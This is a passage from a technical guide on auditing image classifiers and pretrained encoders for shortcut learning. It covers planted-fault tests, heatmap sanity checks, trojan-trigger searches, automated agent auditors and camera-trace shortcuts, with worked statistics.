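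Brown and colleagues measure unfairness with a quantity called separation. They fit two logistic regressions on age, one for the rate of correct detections and one for the rate of false alarms, and average the sizes of the two slopes to get $s$. Error rates differ by a factor of roughly $e^{s\,\Delta a}$ over an age difference of $\Delta a$ years. A separation of 0.0384 gives $e^{0.384}$ = 1.47 over ten years, which they describe as a 47 percent disparity per decade.

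The test then asks whether unfairness falls as the probe's error in predicting age rises. A negative correlation suggests a shortcut.

| Task and training data | Age gap between classes | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age gap increased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | About 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
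| Acne, dermatology data | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

In the three effusion rows, the correlation is strongest where the researchers had made age most useful, as it should be if the test works. These results also confirm that probing alone is not enough. Among networks from which a probe could predict age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average separation was 0.0016 for those trained on balanced data and 0.0384 for those trained on the biased data.

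Brown and colleagues count the use of an attribute as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. With the original effusion data, networks that encoded age less strongly were slightly fairer but detected effusion less well, so some of the use of age may have been legitimate. In a separate test on enlarged hearts, networks that encoded race more clearly were less fair, and some of the fairer networks performed as well as the original, so the use of race is a clearer case of a shortcut.

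For acne, the researchers concluded that a shortcut probably did not cause the networks' unequal performance across ages, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, and the p-value was only just above the usual limit of 0.05, so a small effect of age seems as plausible as none.

The test also depends on $\lambda$ changing how much information about age the networks encode. If every network predicts age about equally well, a correlation near zero is uninformative. A significant correlation shows that a shortcut is present but not how much harm it does. Because the test uses 125 retrained networks, its result is only indirect evidence about the network a hospital is about to use.

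## Checking whether the audit can find a known fault

If an audit finds no shortcut, either the model has none or the audit missed it. To judge which is more likely, auditors need to know how often their methods find a shortcut that is known to be there. They can measure this by testing the methods on models with planted shortcuts.

### Planting faults and counting the results

Someone outside the audit team trains several models on data with a planted shortcut, such as a ruler pasted beside most of the melanomas, and several more on the same images without the ruler. A network may ignore a planted cue, so this person then uses the spurious score to check that the first models rely on the ruler and the others do not. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers planted five cues in the training data of sound classifiers, but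 the models learned only four as shortcuts, so an audit would have been correct not to report the fifth.

The auditors receive the models in random order and do not know which are faulty or how many. They run their usual procedure and report which shortcut, if any, each model relies on. If they name the lighting when the model relies on a ruler, the organiser should count a miss, because the developer would fix the wrong problem.

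Suppose the results for 40 models are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Audit reports a fault | Audit reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 faulty models | 14 hits | 6 misses |
| 20 clean models | 3 false alarms | 17 correct |

The detection rate $h$ is 14/20 = 0.70 and the false alarm rate $a$ is 3/20 = 0.15. Suppose also that, before auditing the real candidate model, the team puts the chance of a fault at $p$ = 0.30. If the audit then finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

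$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{p(1-h)}{p(1-h) + (1-p)(1-a)} = \frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.595} \approx 0.13$$

The clean result lowers the estimated chance of a fault from 30 to 13 percent. The next table shows how the 13 percent figure changes with the detection rate when the other two numbers stay the same.

| Detection rate | Chance of a fault after a clean result | Chance of a fault after a reported fault |
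|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5% | 73% |
| 70% | 13% | 67% |
| 40% | 23% | 53% |
| 15% | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, the audit reports faults as often in clean models as in faulty ones, so its result is not evidence of whether a model is faulty.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Fourteen hits in 20 are compatible with a detection rate from 46 to 88 percent, so the 13 percent could be between 6 and 21. The audio audit raised no false alarms and clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts, but it described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. This is a good result, but three hits in four are compatible with a detection rate as low as 19 percent.

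### Heatmaps of faulty and clean models

Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations from faulty and clean models. Their models sorted hand X-rays into five stages of development, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis and dogs into ten breeds. Each planted cue marked a single class. For example, the hospital tag appeared on hand X-rays of children before puberty. The researchers trained five models for each condition, each starting from different random weights.

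They measured how alike two heatmaps are with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. If $E_f(x)$ is the heatmap of model $f$ for image $x$, and $S$ is the similarity, the three measures are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{known shortcut} &= S\big(E_{\text{faulty}}(x_{\text{cue}}),\ \text{map of the cue alone}\big)\\
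\text{unknown shortcut} &= S\big(E_{\text{faulty}}(x_{\text{plain}}),\ E_{\text{clean}}(x_{\text{plain}})\big)\\
\text{false alarm} &= S\big(E_{\text{clean}}(x_{\text{cue}}),\ E_{\text{faulty}}(x_{\text{cue}})\big)
\end{aligned}$$

A good method should score high on the first measure, because the faulty model's heatmap should highlight the cue. It should score low on the second, which covers the case where an auditor has only images without the cue, because the faulty model's heatmaps should still look different from a clean model's. It should also score low on the third, because a clean model's heatmap should not look like a faulty model's when the cue is present.

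The table gives the results for hand X-rays. The first three methods use the gradient, which is how much the class score would change with each pixel. Guided backpropagation also removes negative signals as they pass back through the network.

| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
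| Tag, unknown shortcut | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known shortcut | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown shortcut | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps located the tag moderately well but not the blurred background, even though the researchers knew where to look. The score for blur may be poor partly because of the choice of target, since a model could detect blur mainly at its border with the sharp part of the image.

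The researchers also compared the clean models' heatmaps with a map of the tag alone. The next table shows the resulting scores beside those of the faulty models.

| Images with a tag | Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Faulty | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Clean | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Faulty | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
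| Knees | Clean | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Faulty | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Clean | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

For knees with SmoothGrad, the scores are almost the same, and for dogs with the plain gradient, the clean models score higher. The index compares whole images, so areas that are blank in both maps may raise all of these scores. But a highlighted tag in one of these heatmaps would give an auditor little reason to conclude that the model relied on it, a problem that an intervention test does not have.

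The unknown-shortcut scores are harder to interpret. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so the faulty and clean models' heatmaps looked fairly different. But two clean models with different starting weights may also produce different heatmaps, and the measure does not include that comparison. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods could not definitively reveal an unknown shortcut.

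#### Concepts and influential training images

The researchers also tested TCAV, using as concepts six regions of the hand that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When they added the planted cue as a seventh concept, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only the six regions, they found no significant difference between faulty and clean models. TCAV raised no false alarms for the clean models, so it is the more trustworthy of the two methods for confirming a suspected visible cue.

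Auditors who don't suspect a particular feature can have software cut images into segments and test each segment as a concept. The software put the tag in its own segment in only a quarter of the examples, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The third kind of explanation, influence functions, estimates which training images most affected a prediction. For a test image with the cue, a faulty model's most influential training images contained the cue more often than a clean model's did. This difference appeared for all three cues, including blur, but to find it an auditor would have to pick a test image with the cue and notice what the training images had in common. A common quality score for this method, the share of influential images from the correct class, was better for the faulty models, so an auditor who relied on it would have trusted them more than the clean ones.

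Because of these differences between cues, a clean result is stronger evidence against some faults than others. Suppose an audit finds 18 of 20 planted tags but only 4 of 20 planted blurs, with a false alarm rate of 10 percent for each. If the team initially puts the chance of each fault at 15 percent, a clean result lowers it to 2 percent for tags but only to 14 percent for blur. It is therefore better to plant several kinds of cue and report each detection rate separately, since the combined rate of 55 percent describes neither tags nor blur.

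### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and gave the other no hint. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no hint | Faulty model, no hint | Clean model, hint | Faulty model, hint |
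|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People rejected the faulty model only when they had a hint and saw TCAV scores, and then only if the cue was visible. Explanations were still of some use without a hint, since the faulty model's median rating was 3 with heatmaps or TCAV and 4 with no explanation. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a team that released models unless someone objected would probably have released this one.

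Professional expertise may not solve the problem. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure with help from either a standard or a deliberately biased AI model. According to McKnight's Senior Living, 226 of the 457 clinicians also saw explanations of the model's predictions. The biased models' explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations did not help clinicians recover from the drop in accuracy the biased models caused. The clinicians were diagnosing patients rather than auditing a model, so people whose only task is to look for faults might do better.

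Poor explanations can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 people tried to predict a classifier's decisions. Those who trained with uninformative explanations did worse than those who trained with none.

### Information that people do not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disputed the conclusion that explanations reveal little about unknown shortcuts. They tested whether a second classifier could classify a model as faulty or clean from a single explanation, rather than measuring how similar two explanations look. They trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 models, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

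The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average error in bits, $\ell$, is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if faulty and clean models produce the same range of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues found that real classifiers often fell too far short of this ideal, so they reported accuracy instead.

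They first compared the two approaches on artificial heatmaps. Ideal heatmaps, which highlighted the planted stripe in exactly the right cases, scored 0.991 on Adebayo and colleagues' unknown-shortcut measure, and pure noise scored 0.996. The divergence scores were 0.82 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.51 for the noise. An auditor could tell only from the divergence scores that the noise contained no information.

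Then they tested real explanations for models that recognised simple computer-generated shapes.

| Images and planted cue | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square in the corner | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3D shapes, square in the corner | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
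| 3D shapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3D shapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

All of these are above 50 percent. For 3D shapes, the faulty models could be identified from their heatmaps at least 98 percent of the time, even when the image had no cue and came from a class unrelated to the cue. The researchers could see nothing in those heatmaps that would have let a person identify the faulty models.

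The two papers are compatible because they measure different things. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar the explanations looked and what people concluded from them, while Cardozo and colleagues measured how much a trained classifier could extract from them. An auditor could use such a classifier only after training many faulty and clean models of the same kind. The classifier was also trained and tested on models with the same planted cue, so the cue was unknown only in that nobody had described it. Nobody has tested whether a classifier trained on models that rely on squares and stripes would recognise one that relies on rulers. The classifier may also have picked up a side effect of planting the cue, which a natural shortcut might not produce.

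### Searching for planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans in an ImageNet network. A trojan links a trigger to a wrong answer. For example, the network labelled some photographs containing a fork as a cicada. Of the 12 triggers, four were small patches, four were styles applied to the whole image and four were everyday objects. Unlike an ordinary shortcut, a trojan lowers accuracy when its trigger appears, but a test set that lacks the right images can miss both.

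The researchers gave 16 attribution methods images that contained a patch trigger and checked whether the heatmaps located it. Most did little or no better than a simple edge detector. They also tested nine methods that generate or search for images likely to set off the fault. For each method, 100 people looked at the results and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Guessing would be correct 12.5 percent of the time, and people using the best single method were correct 49 percent of the time. No method worked for the visual styles, which fits the poor results for blur.

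Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report a follow-up with four secret triggers, all everyday objects, in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. The five entries together made 15 correct guesses out of 20, and two entries named all four triggers. Those two compared the faulty network with a clean one, which an auditor usually doesn't have. Style triggers remained hard to find.

An auditor can plant a fault in a model that has already been trained. Casper, Li and colleagues planted all their trojans by training an existing network for two more passes through the data, which lowered its ordinary accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. They warn that trojans tend to create unusually strong associations, so real faults may be much harder to find. An auditor should therefore treat the detection rate for strong planted faults as an optimistic estimate of the rate for real ones.

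An auditor can plant the same cue at several strengths to find the weakest shortcut the audit can still detect. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers varied how often a patch appeared in the training images of one class. As the patch became more common, it covered more of the pixels that their method ranked as most influential. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a similar test, with shortcut rates from 0 to 100 percent, that checks whether attributions to valid concepts fall as the model relies on them less.

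### Automated auditors

More recent work gives the whole search to an AI agent. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built one from a language model that can generate and edit images and query the audited model. The agent proposes a cue, tests it and writes down a conclusion. It then generates new images with and without the cue, and starts again if the audited model's scores do not match the agent's prediction. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

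The researchers tested the agent on 130 models with 18 types of planted reliance, such as a bird detector that responds less strongly when there is no beach. When the reliance was strong, a language model judge chose the agent's descriptions over those of three simpler methods about 60 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference. The agent did worse on reliances that run against common associations, such as a glasses detector that responds more to young people. Those associations may have limited which cues it considered, as can happen with a human auditor.

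Another ten models each relied on two cues. The agent found both cues in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five where either cue was enough. Li and colleagues think it stopped searching after finding the first cue. Human auditors can make the same mistake, as with the black bar on the tissue slides.

This benchmark is less informative about ordinary audits than its size suggests. The researchers built each model by combining an object detector with a second network that lowered the score when the cue was missing, rather than training the model to learn a shortcut. Every model had a fault, so the test gives no false alarm rate. The same is true of Delzer and Bender's comparison of SpRAy's clusters with known groups. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current language models are much more capable, so repeating the test might give quite different results.

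### Checking the attribution maps

An attribution map can look convincing without depending on the model. An edge detector, for example, will outline a lesion whatever the network has learned. In 2018, a team led by Adebayo proposed two sanity checks for this. In the first, the auditor replaces the network's weights with random values, usually starting from the last layer, and computes the map again. In the second, the auditor trains a network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with the original network's. If the maps barely change in either check, they mostly reflect the image.

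Guided backpropagation fails the first check, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes in its summary of this work. It also had the highest known-shortcut scores for the tag in all three of Adebayo and colleagues' image collections, so an auditor who chose the method that most clearly highlighted a known cue would have chosen it. On ordinary hand X-rays, its similarity between faulty and clean models was 0.75, as would be expected of a method that mainly traces the image.

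The result of a sanity check can depend on how the auditor compares the maps. Suppose three regions have attributions of 10, 11 and 12 before randomisation and 12, 11 and 10 afterwards. The cosine similarity is 0.99, which suggests nothing has changed, but the ranking of the regions has reversed. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reported a similar result when testing the built-in explanations of a vision transformer. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity was still 0.963, but the rank correlation was negative. The overlap between the most important tenth of patches before and after randomisation was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

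LIME and KernelSHAP divide an image into patches of similar colour, hide some of them and record how the output changes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that randomising the weights of two common networks changed which pixels these methods ranked as important, but the maps' local edge patterns still had a correlation of about 0.86 with the originals. The patch outlines come from the image, so a person might think the two maps were much the same. Auditors should therefore compare ranks as well as appearance, and repeat the check for each network they audit. They can't assume that a bigger model will have better maps (*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, 2026).

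A method that passes these checks may still be useless for finding shortcuts. The checks show only that the maps depend on what the network learned. Finding out whether an auditor can learn anything from the maps requires a planted-shortcut test.

### Checking the generated feature images

Generated images that strongly activate a neuron, like those DORA uses, need a different check. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) reasoned that if a generated image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats. They measured the similarity of these activations in every layer of Inception-V1, a network trained on ImageNet, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

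Through the first two thirds of the network, the generated images scored close to 0, meaning that a generated cat was about as similar to real cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers generated these images for the final class outputs, so the result may differ for the hidden neurons that DORA examines.

They also proved a more general limit. A generated image shows approximately where a neuron's activation is highest, but says little about its activation on other images. If activations range from $f_{\min}$ to $f_{\max}$, guessing the midpoint for every image gives an error of at most

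$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

and without strong assumptions about the network, no other way of using the highest and lowest points can guarantee a smaller error. For a neuron with activations from 0 to 10, the guaranteed error is 5, the same as without looking at the generated image. In practice, such images may still be useful, because the proof concerns what an auditor can guarantee, not what usually happens.

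Geirhos and colleagues also point out that people with access to a model can deliberately make its explanations misleading. They recommend using generated images to explore a network, but not to confirm what a neuron does. They also recommend always combining these images with other methods, as Bykov and colleagues did when they tested neuron 154 on real photographs.

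## Auditing pretrained models that others build on

Many companies that sell an image classifier have trained only a small part of it. They download an encoder, a network that another organisation trained on millions or billions of images. The encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the company trains a small classifier on the embeddings of its own labelled images. Most companies keep the encoder's weights fixed, but some retrain them on the new images (fine-tuning). The developer and the buyer of the finished product usually can't inspect the encoder's training images, so they can't use the history of that data to list spurious cues the classifier might rely on.

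### How a classifier inherits a shortcut

An encoder can make a shortcut much easier to learn than the intended feature. Suppose printed text in an X-ray raises one number in the embedding from 0 to 10, while signs of disease raise another from 0 to 1. If both predict the label in the developer's images, the classifier can raise its score by 2 with a weight of 0.2 on the text number or 2 on the disease number. Training methods usually favour small weights, and the smallest combination that raises the score by 2 gets 99 percent of that increase from the text.

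A fine-tuned network can also keep a shortcut that never appears in the developer's images. Training adjusts the weight $w_i$ on a neuron with activation $a_i$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z}\,a_i$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error and $z$ is the weighted sum that the neuron feeds into. If a watermark neuron has an activation of zero on all the new images, this product is always zero, and the errors give training no reason to change the weight. Some training methods slowly shrink all weights, but a short round of fine-tuning may not shrink this one much.

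Neither fault shows up in tests on images from the same collection. Errors start when the product's data change, for instance when a hospital stops printing text on its X-rays or a shop adds a supplier that watermarks its photographs.

### Explaining why two images look similar

An encoder has no class score to explain, so Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, explained the similarity between pairs of images instead. They measured similarity by multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding up the products. Their method, BiLRP, runs layer-wise relevance propagation back from each number $\Phi_k$ in both embeddings. The contribution of region $p$ in image $x$ together with region $q$ in image $x'$ is

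$$R_{pq} = \sum_k R_p\big(\Phi_k(x)\big)\,R_q\big(\Phi_k(x')\big)$$

Suppose two X-rays have the embeddings (3, 1) and (2, 1), so their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If printed text accounts for 2 of the 3 in the first embedding and all of the 2 in the second, and doesn't affect the other number in either, the interaction between the two pieces of text contributes 2 × 2 = 4 of the 7.

The researchers applied this to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. They used its embeddings to train a COVID-19 classifier. All the positive X-rays came from a varied collection on GitHub, while most of the negative ones came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6 percent. The classifier got all 45 NIH test images right but labelled 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images as COVID-19. On the GitHub images alone, accuracy was 75.2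 percent.

BiLRP showed that pairs of positive images were similar because both contained text-like annotations. BiLRP didn't need the diagnosis or source of each image, so an auditor could have found this before anyone trained the classifier. The measured false alarm rate was 40 percent, but with only 25 images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 61 percent. An auditor would have to erase the text to find out how many of the ten false alarms it caused.

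Kauffmann and colleagues then examined three general encoders. On photographs of trucks, CLIP relied partly on a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck. On photographs of fish, all three responded to the people holding or standing near the fish and hardly at all to the fish. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers built on each encoder and of an ordinary network trained with labels.

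| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added to all | Fish, original | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The network trained with labels also lost 2 points on the fish, so images with people may be harder. That would not explain most of the 7.5-point drop for Barlow Twins.

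The researchers trace these differences to how each encoder learned. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and text or a face in the picture often helps identify the right caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to give two crops of one photograph similar embeddings. A person in the middle of the photograph is likely to appear in both crops, so the encoder can match them without using the fish.

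### A defect detector that relied on fine detail

Factories often use anomaly detectors, which learn from pictures of intact products and flag anything that looks different. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple one, D2Neighbors, whose anomaly score is roughly the squared distance between a new image $x$ and the nearest training images $u$. To explain the score, they split this distance into patterns $v_k$ that range from coarse to fine:

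$$\lVert x-u\rVert^2 = \sum_k \big(v_k^\top (x-u)\big)^2$$

For example, if two neighbouring pixels differ from the training image by 3 and 1, the squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. Their average difference of 2 contributes 4 + 4 = 8. The deviations from that average, +1 and −1, are the fine pattern and contribute 1 + 1 = 2.

Pixel heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, with some weight on the background. Splitting the scores by pattern showed that the background contributed mainly through very fine detail. The researchers then replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with a better version that smooths them slightly. This removed the fine detail and lowered the anomaly scores, so more defects fell below the detector's threshold and the share missed rose from 4 to 26 percent, although image quality had improved. D2Neighbors' F1 score, which combines the share of defects found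 with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector built on a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. When the input was slightly blurred, D2Neighbors scored 0.94 before the software change and 0.93 after it.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) had earlier found similar faults in three other types of detector. The researchers took each detector's detection accuracy (AUROC) and subtracted the overlap between its heatmap and the true defect, with both on a scale of 0 to 100. For toothbrushes, one detector had an AUROC of 96.4 but an overlap of only 20.4, a difference of 76. The researchers blame the structure of the detectors, which would mean that more training images won't fix the faults. A low overlap can also result from a poor heatmap, so this score is better for choosing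 which detectors to examine than for rejecting one.

### Artifact neurons after fine-tuning

Even retraining every weight may leave an artifact neuron in place. Bykov and colleagues fine-tuned all of DenseNet121 on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. They had already found a neuron for Latin text using DORA, which searches for unusual neurons. Its AUROC was 0.84 before fine-tuning and 0.81 afterwards. The neuron for Chinese characters behaved similarly, and DORA still flagged both as outliers.

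The Latin-text neuron may have survived because it helped read the side markers on X-rays, which were a shortcut in the COVID-19 models that DeGrave and colleagues audited. This explanation is less plausible for Chinese characters, which are presumably rare in X-rays from a US hospital. For either script, an auditor would have to add text to X-rays to find out whether it affects the fine-tuned network's diagnoses.

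Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether retraining on clean data removes a shortcut from a model's predictions. They trained a skin-lesion classifier on images in which coloured patches appeared only beside ordinary moles, in 1.5 percent of the mole images. They then retrained it on 700 clean images per class. Accuracy on clean test images rose, but accuracy with a patch pasted into every image barely changed. A developer who fine-tunes on clean data therefore can't assume the old shortcut is gone.

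### Naming shortcuts from a classifier's weights

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEE, a method that, unlike slice discovery, doesn't need images on which the shortcut fails. CLIP places images and words in the same space, so an auditor using BEE can compare a classifier's weights directly with the embedding of a word.

BEE starts each class's weights at the embedding of the class name, such as "fire truck", and trains them on the labelled images. The weights drift towards whatever helps to recognise the class. Meanwhile, software writes captions for the training images and extracts phrases from them, and a language model removes the phrases related to any class. BEE scores each remaining phrase $c$ for class $k$ by

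$$s_{k,c} = w_k^\top M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^\top M(c)$$

where $w_k$ are the trained weights and $M(c)$ is the embedding of the phrase. If "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 with the weights for "fire truck" and 0.05 with those of the least similar class, it scores 0.25. "Street", with 0.12 and 0.08, scores only 0.04. BEE then keeps the phrases above the point where the curve of ranked scores bends most sharply.

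The researchers applied BEE to a CLIP classifier trained on ImageNet and tested three of the phrases it flagged. For each test they generated 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 of the animal with the flagged cue, and checked them by hand.

| Animal and added cue | Correct without cue | Correct with cue | Wrong class suggested by the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl, firemen | 100% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
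| Mexican hairless dog, man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog, shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

The first result is the strongest, because almost all the errors went to the class that BEE had predicted. For the Bernese mountain dog, more than half of the errors went to other classes. Some of these errors may have occurred because the dog was smaller or partly hidden in the busier pictures. Pictures of the dog beside unrelated food would have helped separate the two effects. The researchers chose these three cases themselves, so the results don't show how often BEE flags a harmless phrase.

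A separate experiment on Waterbirds gives some evidence on that point. The researchers removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training data. Penalising the classifier for favouring one class on BEE's phrases raised worst-group accuracy from 43.2 to 57.9 percent, compared with 46.6 percent for random phrases unrelated to the classes. For blond hair, the same penalty only raised it from 9.6 to 10.4 percent.

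Other networks trained on ImageNet made the same mistakes, to varying degrees. With firemen in the picture, ResNet50 recognised the peafowl 30.1 percent of the time and a Swin transformer 81.5 percent. Since these networks don't use CLIP, Păduraru and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts BEE finds come more from the labelled data than from the encoder. Kauffmann and colleagues' tests suggest the opposite, because truck logos lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points and that of the network trained with labels by only 0.6. Shortcuts can evidently come from either the labelled data or the encoder, so auditing only one could miss them.

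### Traces of the camera and the file

BEE can only flag cues that appear in a caption, and no caption mentions how strongly a phone compressed the picture. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether 47 encoders recorded this kind of processing anyway. They processed ImageNet photographs in different ways and trained a linear probe to identify the processing from the embedding. With the best vision-language encoders, the family that includes CLIP, the probe exceeded 80 percent accuracy for six levels of JPEG compression, where guessing would give 17 percent. It did as well for three levels of sharpening and three of resizing. Encoders trained without labels or captions were generally the least sensitive to processing.

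The probe could also detect traces of the camera. The researchers masked the central 95 percent of each photograph, so that the scene would help little, and used the probe to predict which of nine manufacturers had made the camera. Its accuracy was above 20 percent for every vision-language encoder and above 30 percent for some, compared with 11 percent for guessing.

To find out whether this matters, they photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then tested whether encoders could match each photograph to its partner by similarity. Every encoder did worse when the other pictures in the collection came from the same type of camera as the first photograph than when they came from the other type. An encoder with nearly perfect results could drop below 85 percent, because it sometimes ranked a picture of a different object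 taken with the same type of camera above a picture of the same object taken with the other type.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and found that camera settings correlate with what people photograph. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. An encoder can therefore use traces of the lens as evidence of football.

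They tested this by assigning one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and recompressing some or all of its images with that setting. The more strongly the setting correlated with the class, the more the trained networks relied on the setting. These networks also became better at identifying the camera's manufacturer and the amount of resizing, although the researchers had manipulated only the JPEG settings. Networks trained on parts of LAION with stronger or weaker natural correlations showed the same pattern.

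A heatmap is little help here because compression, like the tint of a tissue slide, affects every part of the picture. Stojnić and colleagues instead classify each test image by its nearest labelled neighbours under two conditions. In one, images of the correct class share the test image's JPEG setting and the others have a different one. In the other, this is reversed. The measure is the difference in accuracy:

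$$\Delta = \lvert A_{\text{correct class shares setting}} - A_{\text{other classes share setting}} \rvert$$

If accuracy is 80 percent in the first condition and 74 percent in the second, $\Delta$ is 6 points. For a ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, $\Delta$ was only 2.7 points for JPEG compression and 4.2 for resizing, even though real data would rarely be this unfavourable. The problem should be more serious for more sensitive encoders, or when one clinic compresses its images differently and also sees most of the sick patients.

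Varying colour and blur more strongly during training reduced these two figures to 1.4 and 1.8 points, and lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.2 to 77.3 percent. A developer with a finished encoder can instead add a single layer trained to hide the JPEG setting, which brought the figures to 0.8 and 2.3 points with a similar loss of accuracy. But a product that detects AI-generated pictures may need these traces, since the networks most sensitive to them were the best at that task in the researchers' tests. The developer should therefore specify whether the model may use the traces.

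### Vision-language models as classifiers

CLIP can also classify images without further training. The developer writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and the software picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the image's. CLIP may have learned a shortcut from the captions it was trained on, even though this method uses no labelled images. On Waterbirds, Păduraru and colleagues measured 84.2 percent average accuracy and 35.2 percent worst-group accuracy. When they added the backgrounds that BEE had flagged to the class descriptions, worst-group accuracy rose to 50.3 percent and the average did not fall.

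Models that answer written questions about an image can also take a shortcut through the text. *Chimera* (2025) tested 15 such models on recognising things in pictures without showing them the pictures. Any score clearly above the baseline had to come from patterns in the question and the answer options. The effect was about 15 percent for open-source models and smaller for larger models. Today's models are much stronger, so this figure may be out of date, but the test is easy to repeat. If a model picks the right diagnosis from four options 40 percent of the time without an X-ray, it can work out some of the answers from the options alone.

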